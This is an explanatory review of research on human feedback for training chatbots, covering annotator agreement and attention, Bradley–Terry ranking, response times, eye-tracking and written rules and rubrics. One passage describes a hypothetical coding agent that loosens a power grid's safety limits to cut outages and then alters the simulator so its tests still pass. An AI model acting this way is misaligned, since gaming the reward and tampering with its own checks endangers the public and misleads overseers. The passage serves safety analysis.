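In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to discover which features predict people's choices, whereas researchers studying length or assertiveness have to decide in advance what to look for. The team first turned each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network then learned to describe the difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for an average pair. A language model read examples of each feature and described it in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when length stays the same.

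They applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of the results. LMArena is a public website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
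| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

On average, the features improved on guessing by 67% as much as a full reward model did. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that five to ten features account for much of what could be predicted in each of six datasets. The annotators' verdicts could still depend heavily on rules and on interactions between features, as could the expert judgments to which psychologists fitted weighted sums.

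The result for sustainability shows how an overall verdict can hide an interaction between an answer's topic and the user's question. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism probably isn't the main explanation, since most of these annotators placed themselves on the political left or centre. A reward model might still learn to penalize the topic everywhere, including in answers to people who want to reduce their energy use.

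The method is also poorly suited to finding rare faults or factual errors. It uses only 32 features, so a fault that appears in one answer in a thousand is unlikely to get its own feature. Movva and colleagues note that the numbers they used to summarise answers probably don't capture whether an answer is correct.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses a similar approach on a smaller scale. A language model read examples of people's choices and proposed features that might explain them. One run produced 12, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. In a test of only 291 pairs, a weighted sum of such features predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the answers directly.

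### How often annotators agree

Annotators disagree about a substantial share of pairs, and they often disagree with their own earlier verdicts. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, higher than the 60–75% range used for comparison. Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people rated each answer.

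| Dataset | Agreement |
|---|---|
| TaP | Two people chose the same answer nearly 80% of the time |
| HelpSteer2 | No substantial disagreement on 76% of pairs (kappa 0.39) |
| MultiPref | No substantial disagreement on 61% of pairs (kappa 0.27) |
| Memory-Aware Reward Modeling | The same person preferred the same answer three days later 68% of the time |

*Kappa* measures agreement between annotators, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. On a similar scale, Hosking and colleagues found agreement of 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request, but 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

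The 68% figure comes from only 75 comparisons by ten people. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%). The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences, which removed many of the close cases.

### Carelessness, unclear questions and taste

Developers need to know why annotators disagree because each cause calls for a different response. If annotators make independent careless mistakes, more labels will help. If they interpret the question differently, the developers should rewrite it. If they have different tastes, a single reward model will favour some users over others. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) also lists ambiguity in the material itself as a cause of disagreement.

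Zhang and colleagues read samples of disagreements and looked for likely causes. A disagreement could have more than one.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements between annotators reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes, but they inferred these causes by reading the answers. Two answers usually differ in length or format, so a reader can often attribute a disagreement to taste even when one annotator chose carelessly.

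People sometimes contradict their own verdicts, which suggests that chance may play a larger part. Suppose annotators have identical tastes, but each gives her settled verdict only 80% of the time. The same person would then repeat her verdict 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, as in the memory study. Four such annotators would be unanimous on only 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 41% of pairs and disagree on the other 59%. Disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence of different tastes, though the 59% isn't directly comparable with the 39% for MultiPref, which leaves out some mild disagreements.

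Better evidence comes from preferences that persist across many choices. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators in one dataset prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, while most prefer lists. Learning each person's format preference from 16 conversations improved predictions of that person's other choices. The improvement was small (1.1 points on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100), but if these preferences were only chance, they wouldn't help predict a person's later choices.

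Unclear wording is harder to detect. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Both may answer consistently, so asking them the same question again won't reveal the misunderstanding. Clearer instructions won't remove every disagreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) concludes that some preferences remain ill-defined even with a structured procedure.

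Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for people who had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 cases the content gave the person no real basis for a preference, and in 14 the person could reasonably have judged the answer in more than one way. Only four seemed to result from confusion or careless reading.

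They argue that inattention can't fully explain such inconsistency because annotators who pass attention checks are also inconsistent. But those checks may detect only extreme inattention. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, annotators gave lower ratings more than 97% of the time when an answer belonged to a different prompt, so nearly all of them were paying some attention. Yet annotators in the second experiment missed most of the factual errors in ordinary answers.

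### Asking about one quality at a time

Separate questions can draw attention to qualities that an annotator might otherwise overlook. Hosking and colleagues found that almost every fault correlated more strongly with overall scores when the annotators had checked for faults first. They think this happened because the questions influenced what people considered. But part of the increase may have occurred simply because the same people marked the faults and gave those scores. Someone who believes an answer contains an error will naturally score it lower than someone who didn't notice one.

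Annotators' ratings on separate questions also influence one another. When a chatbot's answer was a response to a different prompt, annotators were more likely to say that it contained factual errors or contradicted itself, although the mismatch causes neither problem. They may have formed a bad first impression and let it affect their other ratings.

Developers can lose a correct observation when they combine the labels. Suppose each of four annotators independently has a 30% chance of noticing a dangerous dose. At least three of them will notice it only 8% of the time, so a majority vote will usually miss it. But at least one will notice it 76% of the time, so developers could send an answer to an expert whenever anyone reports a dangerous error. If each annotator wrongly reports 3% of safe answers, the expert would also have to check about 11% of the safe ones.

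### Marking the fault and limiting harm

An annotator who notices the wrong dose can also mark where it is. A comparison conveys at most one bit, whereas pointing to one faulty sentence among 16 equally likely ones conveys four. With the mark, the reward model's training data also identifies the dose as the problem, rather than the tone or layout. Hosking and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues that used scores for individual passages in RLHF. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking people which features of an example they prefer, as well as which example. Neither approach helps with errors that people miss.

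Developers can also keep harm out of the overall verdict by asking annotators a separate question about it. They train a second model to predict the answers, then train the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average predicted harm below a limit. The training software raises the penalty for harm until the chatbot stays within the limit. Unlike the penalty of 2.94 points in the earlier dosage example, this penalty doesn't depend on how often annotators rejected dangerous answers in the comparisons. A limit on average harm still permits an occasional dangerous answer.

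Correcting the safety labels can make a large difference even without a separate limit. Movva and colleagues found pairs on LMArena in which voters had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, and reversed up to 1,000 of the labels most strongly associated with this pattern. A reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its performance on other tests didn't get significantly worse. The researchers could make this correction because they had identified the problem with their method and had judged the voters' preference undesirable.

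Separate harm ratings can also be inconsistent. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. If developers set the threshold for harm at 50, whether this annotator's rating marked the request as harmful would depend on its wording.

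### Weighting labels by estimated care

Developers could discard labels from inconsistent annotators or give them less weight. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Their consistency doesn't necessarily make them better judges, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether either approach would improve a reward model.

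Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each label its own weight instead. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias, a predictable error of human judgment, influenced the person's choice. The weight is then

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k controls how sharply the weight falls around that point. The weight multiplies the difference between the two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a label with a low weight has less influence on the reward model.

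Suppose k is 10 and θ is 0.5. A label with an estimated 30% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.88, and one with a 70% chance gets 0.12. If three annotators miss an error and one catches it, the three suspect labels have a combined weight of 0.36, less than the careful annotator's 0.88. If all four miss it, all the labels are wrong, and reducing their weights doesn't correct them.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to produce common errors. In one famous example, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

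On the larger of two datasets, a model not trained on these labels chose the right answer 42.4% of the time. Training with equal weights lowered this to 1.8%, while training with the new weights raised it to 67.6%. The new weights did not significantly lower the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness.

The improvement depended heavily on whether the language model could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases that it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the weights improved results by over 80 percentage points. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, they improved results by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where the language model's judgments tended to be backwards.

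Because the language model already judges which of two answers is more biased, developers could train the chatbot directly on those judgments. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random weights, so their results don't show how much the human labels added. It would help to compare their method, preferably using labels from real people, with training on the language model's judgments alone.

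A simpler way to estimate how careful annotators are is to record how they work. According to Horter and colleagues, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, an earlier work, used signals such as clicks and time spent to estimate how difficult a judgment was. Such signals could identify an annotator who chose after three seconds, but not one who slowly read a confidently worded answer and believed it.

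## Limited attention and the votes on Chatbot Arena

When an annotator believes a confident but wrong answer, her label looks just like one from somebody who checked every fact. In Xing's mathematical model of this problem, people examine some pairs of answers much more effectively than others. The model helps distinguish errors that more labels can fix from errors that would remain.

### Value, attention and default

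The Bradley–Terry model takes answer A's lead over answer B to be ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who choose A. This quantity, called the *log-odds*, is about 0.4 for a 60–40 split. Xing breaks it down further:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

Value is how good an answer would seem to someone who had considered everything relevant. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that determines how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. The default is a tendency to choose A for reasons other than its value, such as its position on the screen, its length or its assertive tone.

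Xing motivates the formula with *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which people examine something only as far as the effort seems worthwhile, but does not fully derive it from that theory. Most importantly, attention can differ between pairs. According to Horter and colleagues, earlier methods let people's reliability vary with the annotator or the kind of feedback, but not with the individual comparison.

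Without a default, votes will split evenly if the two options have equal value or if annotators pay very little attention. Other splits are just as ambiguous. If 60% of annotators choose A, all the explanations in this invented table fit equally well.

| Explanation | Value of A minus value of B | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and people examine the pair closely | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
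| A is much better, but people mostly miss the difference | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The answers are equally good, but people like A's format | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A is worse, but people like its format a lot | −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

A Bradley–Terry model learns a lead of 0.4 for A in every case. Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly, so a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity. If developers could rule out defaults, they could tell from the majority which answer is better, but still not by how much.

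Developers can learn more by changing the conditions. They could swap the answers' positions to detect a preference for the left side of the screen, or give a random half of the annotators a fact-checking tool. If A is much better and the tool raises attention from 0.1 to 1, the share choosing A should rise from 60% to 98%. If people were already examining the pair closely, that share should hardly change.

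### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Uneven attention can also put the fitted scores in the wrong order. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. B and C might be identical except for one easily spotted wrong figure, while A is organised differently from both. The table uses a version in which annotators compare each pair equally often.

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Share choosing the better answer | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
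|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first even though it is the second-best answer. B scores higher than A because it beats C easily, while A beats C only narrowly.

A million more labels would leave these scores almost unchanged. The ranking also depends on which pairs the developers collect. If annotators compared A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted scores would put A first, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

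In this example, the labels contain the right ranking, and the developers could find it by counting the votes for each pair. Counting votes fails when a default makes the majority wrong.

A set of scores can fit the data exactly only if the log-odds figures sum to zero around a loop, because each figure would be a difference between two scores and (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0. Here the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no set of scores fits exactly. Statisticians call the part that doesn't cancel the *cyclic component*. Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that an actual cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, appears only when the cyclic component outweighs the part that scores can represent.

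### The price of low attention

Even when attention does not distort the ranking, a lack of it makes labels less informative. Xing gives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better:

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ × tanh(βδ/2))

α is the acceptable chance of error, β is attention and δ is the size of the difference in value. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, nearly equals its input when the input is small. The bound assumes independent labels, no default and a known level of attention. The table uses δ = 1 and α = 0.05, and also lists the number of labels that a simple majority vote would need.

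| Attention | Share choosing the better answer | Bits per label | Lower bound on labels | Labels for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | about 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0018 | about 324 | about 1,080 |

When voters give a comparison a tenth of the attention, each label is about a hundredth as informative, so developers need roughly a hundred times as many labels. Collecting that many is expensive, but developers can afford it.

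Collecting more votes doesn't correct a distortion. Suppose attention is 0.1 and a default of 0.4 favours the worse answer, perhaps because it is longer. The log-odds of choosing the better answer are then 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so 57% of annotators choose the worse one. Raising attention to 1 would change the log-odds to 0.6, and 65% would choose correctly.

Low attention can also lead software to choose uninformative pairs to label next. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label tells us most about the difference between two answers when the vote is close to even, so the software may favour those pairs. But if the vote is even because nobody can see the difference, each new label is nearly random.

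### Small cycles in 15,001 votes

To look for signs of uneven attention in real data, Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. The data contained 57,477 comparisons between 64 chatbots. Xing dropped the ties, which made up 31%, and then the pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes. From the remaining pairs, Xing kept the largest connected group, which had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots.

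The cyclic component accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Some cyclic variation would appear by chance even if a single score for each chatbot were exactly right, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from such scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was rarely as large as in the real votes (p = 0.008).

The misfit is real but very small. Using one score per chatbot loses about 0.0034 bits per vote, or 0.0013 after allowing for noise. The latter figure is roughly the loss from predicting an even split when one chatbot wins 52% of the time. The result is also somewhat fragile. It remained significant with a minimum of 50 or 200 votes per pair, but counting ties as half a win for each side weakened it to p = 0.06. It was no longer significant when Xing counted ties this way and also included pairs with few votes.

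Limited attention is only one possible cause of cycles. Three perfectly attentive voters can produce a cycle if one ranks the chatbots A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Pooling votes across prompts can also produce a cycle if different chatbots are good at different subjects. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes that choices can form cycles when different aspects matter most in different comparisons. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that a majority vote among three separate scores can produce cycles of any length.

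Xing acknowledges the problem of pooling and does not claim to have shown that limited attention caused the cycles. Separate results for each type of prompt give only weak support for that explanation. The cyclic share was 8.1% for coding prompts, against 4.5% expected from noise, and 4.1% for creative prompts, against an expected 2.9%. Mathematics prompts showed no excess. Xing argues that coding answers are the hardest to evaluate, but mathematical answers can also be hard to check, and the coding result could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

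The small misfit also doesn't show that voters notice what matters. If they missed the same proportion of every difference, all the log-odds would shrink by the same factor, and a single set of scores would still fit perfectly. A single set would also fit if each chatbot gained a fixed advantage from its style, so a chatbot that won votes by sounding sure of itself could rank too high without creating any cycles.

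Cycles matter more where they are larger. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites examples from animal dominance, competitive games and human judgment, and warns that a model that leaves out cycles distorts the ranking in such cases. A more flexible model can describe the cycles, but developers can't use it to determine whether inattention or differences in taste produced them.

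### What the speed of a choice reveals

Developers could learn more from a vote by recording how long it took. In the *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions, a person's evidence fluctuates randomly but drifts towards the option she prefers. Each option has a boundary, and she decides when the evidence reaches one of them. A stronger preference makes the evidence drift faster, so she usually decides sooner. The time a vote takes might therefore show how large the difference between two options is, even for a perfect judge, whose choices alone never show it.

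Xing tested the idea on data from an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, more than the choice did but still little, since telling the four possible sizes apart can take up to two bits. People averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

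Participants in the same experiment varied widely. Each additional step of difference between the bars raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for one participant and 2.70 for another. Eyesight and effort may explain part of that sixfold range, so it doesn't measure attention alone.

Response times could help most when annotators want different things. Suppose three-quarters of them slightly prefer A (a drift of 0.5) and a quarter strongly prefer B (a drift of −2), with boundaries at 1 and −1. A wins 55% of the votes, although the average preference is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.125, which favours B. The people who strongly prefer B decide in about half the time the others take. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) gives quick choices more weight and proves that, with enough votes, the result approaches the true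 average preference even if each anonymous annotator votes only once.

They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The method scored about 0.998 and a Bradley–Terry model scored 0.993–0.994, where 1 means that the estimated tradeoff points in exactly the right direction. Both scores were close to perfect, so these data left little room for improvement.

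Other theoretical work supports the idea. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't adapt to every new kind of person from choices alone, but can if it also uses response times and people's decisions follow the drift-diffusion model. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes a method that uses response times to learn rewards from fewer comparisons. Small errors in modelling those times don't bias the learned reward.

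The main difficulty is that people can be slow for other reasons. Echenique and colleagues assume that all annotators share the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. Someone with the same slight preference for A but boundaries twice as far away would take 3.3 times as long on average, so the method would underestimate the strength of her preference. Reading two chatbot answers also takes much longer than looking at two bars. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard datasets for training chatbots don't yet record response times, so developers can't easily check how well the adjustments work.

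Response times may not reveal hidden errors either. The angles of the bars were clearly visible, but an annotator can miss a dangerous dose entirely. If she misses it and quickly chooses the more detailed answer, a method that treats fast choices as more reliable will give her mistake extra weight.

### Watching people read

Records of what annotators look at could reveal some of these mistakes. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare chatbot answers whose text was blurred until they moved the mouse over it. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

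Participants often decided before they finished reading. They rarely skipped the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more words towards the end, particularly in the answer they rejected. They could easily miss a warning or a wrong dose in the last paragraph. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of answers.

Skipping text can be reasonable, because a bad opening may be enough to decide which answer is better. People who disagreed about a pair read about the same proportion of the words as people who agreed, but they read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and were more likely to go back and forth between the answers. People who agreed were more likely to reread something. These differences are consistent with close decisions taking longer, but they are too small to identify individual bad labels. The blurred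 text also made reading less natural, and some participants in a pilot complained that it slowed them down.

Eye-tracking avoids the blurring but usually requires special equipment. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they judged chatbot answers, and found that they read preferred answers differently from the others. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a system that records gaze and mouse position about ten times a second while people talk to chatbots. Users are asked to avoid factual questions, so the data will probably be of little use for studying missed factual errors.

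It is also hard to know whether looking at something makes people choose it. In the experiment with tilted bars, an extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real difference. But people may look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it. Gaze is more useful as evidence of what people didn't consider. If voters never looked at the sentence with the dose, their votes aren't evidence that they considered the dose acceptable.

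### When more labels cannot help

The minimum error that Cao derives comes from a standard result called *Fano's inequality*. Suppose a machine has to work out which of M equally likely objectives a person has, and her feedback carries at most C bits about it. Then

chance of error ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possible objectives, log₂ M is 10. One comparison carries at most one bit, so the machine will be wrong at least 80% of the time. The number of labels in the training data doesn't appear in the formula.

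That is because the machine in this theorem receives only one signal about each target. This is still true in Cao's analysis of training data, which draws a new target for every label. The result fits a chatbot that has to guess what a stranger wants from one ambiguous message, because even a million messages from other people won't reveal what the stranger meant.

Developers who want to convey one fixed objective can ask about it many times. If the answers are independent given the objective, n answers can carry up to n × C bits, and the bound becomes 1 − (nC + 1)/10. It reaches zero after nine perfect yes-or-no answers, 48 labels from annotators who are right 75% of the time (0.19 bits per label), or about 5,000 labels at the 0.0018 bits per label in the low-attention example. Beyond that point the formula no longer rules out success, but it doesn't guarantee it. Xing uses the same inequality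 but adds up the information from successive labels, so more labels can help in that result.

Cao's conclusion still holds for a distinction that nobody notices, because C is then zero.

### How many bits a safe reward needs

How much information developers need to convey also depends on how powerful the machine is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would be too incompetent to do this, but a very capable one might do it easily.

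Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that a reward must carry about what the designer wants if the agent's results are to stay above a chosen safety threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × K

Here p is the highest average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome across the environments it might face. K measures how far the safety threshold lies above the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal. Suppose values run from −1 to 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary goal yields 0.001, including an allowance for variation. Then K is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward must carry at least 4 million bits, which would take at least 4 million comparisons even if every label were perfect.

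Dividing by p makes the number so large because the designer has to choose the reward before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. If the agent probably can't reach a given safe outcome, the reward needs to rank a long list of safe outcomes above the dangerous ones. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, not measurements.

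The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know its environment and find the best possible way to maximize the reward. The reward must depend only on outcomes and stay fixed. The designer's values must also be independent across outcomes, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a nearly identical one.

Real preferences generalise much better than that. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. If it could reach some group half the time, the same K would require only 8 bits. They argue that grouping is unlikely to help much in practice, using a special case in which the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. That assumption is doubtful for broad groups, because an agent that can't keep the grid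 running in one way may well be able to do so in another.

They also describe two ways to reduce the danger without sending more information in advance. One is to limit how hard the agent pursues its reward, for example with a penalty for moving away from harmless behaviour, like the penalty that keeps a chatbot near its starting point in RLHF. They prove that, under mild conditions, some reward carrying very little information can do better than uninformed behaviour with such a penalty, but they don't show how to find that reward or the right penalty. The other is to keep updating the reward while the agent works. The designer could answer questions about the outcomes the agent is considering, instead of ranking millions that may never arise.

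## Stating rules in words and rubrics

A person who wants a strict rule can state it. If an annotator has never seen an otherwise excellent answer that contains a dangerous dose, her comparisons can't show that she would reject it, but she can write "never give a dangerous dose". Spoken remarks helped robots interpret awkward pushes for much the same reason. The annotator still has to think of the rule, and the machine has to interpret it as she meant it.

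### Telling and showing

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) had 208 teacher-learner pairs play an online game in which the learner moved around a screen collecting coloured shapes. Each shape was worth plus or minus one point, and only the teacher could see which. The shapes came in two colours and two forms, either solid or hollow, making eight kinds. After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent chat messages, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. At the end, the learners had to say what each kind of shape was worth.

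The simplest rule depended on one feature, such as colour. A harder rule depended on how two features combined. For example, solid pink and hollow blue shapes might be good and the other combinations bad, so no one could judge a shape by its colour alone. The hardest rule depended on all three features.

Words helped most with the harder rules. In the researchers' fitted model, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with words as with demonstrations for the simplest rule, 2.3 times as high for the two-feature interaction, and 3.6 times as high for the hardest rule. Both groups did worse as the rules became more complex, but people who learned from demonstrations were more likely to settle on a rule that was too simple. For example, someone who sees her teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good.

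This advantage depended on teachers being able to name the features. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers could see what each shape was worth but not its colour, form or fill. They sent messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", so learners had to work out what those shapes had in common. Learners generally managed this with the simplest rule, but these pairs earned fewer points over the ten rounds than pairs who used demonstrations, which suggests they learned more slowly. With the two-feature rule, learners did much worse than those whose teachers could name the features.

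Demonstrations worked about as well as before, and three-quarters of them earned the most points possible. A teacher can play a round perfectly without knowing what the good shapes have in common, but the learner then has to work that out. With the two-feature rule, teachers who gave demonstrations found the game easy, but their learners found it hard. So people who can recognise good behaviour but can't describe it should probably demonstrate it, as long as the machine can find the pattern.

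People also leave things out when they explain. In an earlier experiment, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers immediately told the learner about the most valuable objects, pink circles. They mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019) compared learning a concept from words with learning it from labelled examples. They recruited 224 people and paired them. In each pair, a teacher studied 50 drawings of plants or animals, learned which ones belonged to an invented species, and explained the species to a student in a chat. Both then classified 50 new drawings. The 50 concepts ranged from single features, such as bugs without wings, to combinations, such as flowers with purple petals or thorns.

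On average, the students were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers, and the chats took 57 seconds less than the teachers had spent on the examples. The real time saving may be smaller, because teachers had to click on all 50 drawings even if they didn't need to. The saving did not clearly depend on the type of rule.

The students also picked up their teachers' mistakes. On average, their answers differed from their own teacher's on 11.1 of the 50 drawings, and from those of other teachers of the same concept on 13.5. The largest gaps in accuracy came from a few teachers who chose odd descriptions, including one who described the wingless bugs as "like a worm".

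Words should work especially well for numerical thresholds, though neither experiment included one. The car buyer who failed to convey her limit with examples could have said "at most $19,000". She could do this because she knows the number, but someone who wants answers that are "not too long" may not have one in mind.

### Scores, comments and corrections

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much faster a machine can learn from comments than from scores. In one example, the machine has to find a hidden solution with several steps. The table applies the paper's results to a solution with five steps and ten options for each. The figures show how the difficulty grows rather than the exact number of attempts.

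| Feedback on an attempt | How the difficulty grows | Five steps, ten options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | options^steps | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first mistake | options × steps | 50 |
| The correction of the first mistake | steps | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

A machine that learns only that its attempt is wrong may have to try nearly every combination of steps. If it learns that step three is the first mistake, it can keep steps one and two and try another option for step three.

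Demonstrations work best here because this machine has only one problem to solve, and showing the full solution leaves nothing to infer. They did worse than words in the game with coloured shapes because learners there had to work out a rule they could apply to new rounds.

Under certain assumptions, Xu and colleagues prove that learning from comments is never harder than learning from scores. The machine must be able to tell which possible objectives a comment rules out, and the true objective must be among those it considers. The comments may contain errors, but on average they must not favour a false objective over the true one. An annotator who regularly praises confident but wrong answers as accurate would violate that last condition.

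### Rules in early chatbot training

Developers have trained chatbots on written rules for several years. In 2022, DeepMind introduced Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow 23 rules, such as not giving medical advice and not claiming to be human. Raters took one rule at a time, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether it had. DeepMind trained a model to predict these judgments, then used the model's predictions and people's overall preferences to train Sparrow. After training, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

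A rater who checks one rule has much less to keep in mind than one who gives an overall verdict. Like a separate question about harm, a rule check also records violations that an overall verdict might miss because the answer is otherwise good.

OpenAI's *rule-based rewards*, published in 2024, replaced most of the human judgments with a language model's. The researchers had found that annotators given vague instructions relied on their own assumptions. When ranking answers about self-harm, for example, some annotators preferred those that gave a US hotline number, which would not help people in other countries.

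The researchers instead wrote short statements about answers, such as "contains an apology" or "judges the user". A language model estimated whether each statement was true. The researchers then added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model, with weights fitted to a small set of ranked answers. On a measure that penalized both unsafe answers and needless refusals, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

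### A medical rubric and its points

Sparrow's rules applied to every conversation, but developers now often use a separate rubric for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, based on reference answers. During training, another language model checked the chatbot's answers against each criterion. In one version of the method, the reward was

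reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer puts a full correction at 780 mEq (a unit of dose) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

The table shows the rubric, with the points the language model assigned and the weights the researchers used in training. It also lists scores for two invented answers. Answer A does everything well except that an extra zero turns the recommended dose into 1,500 mEq. Answer B recommends the right dose but leaves out several details.

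| Criterion | Category | Points | Training weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 5 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 5 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
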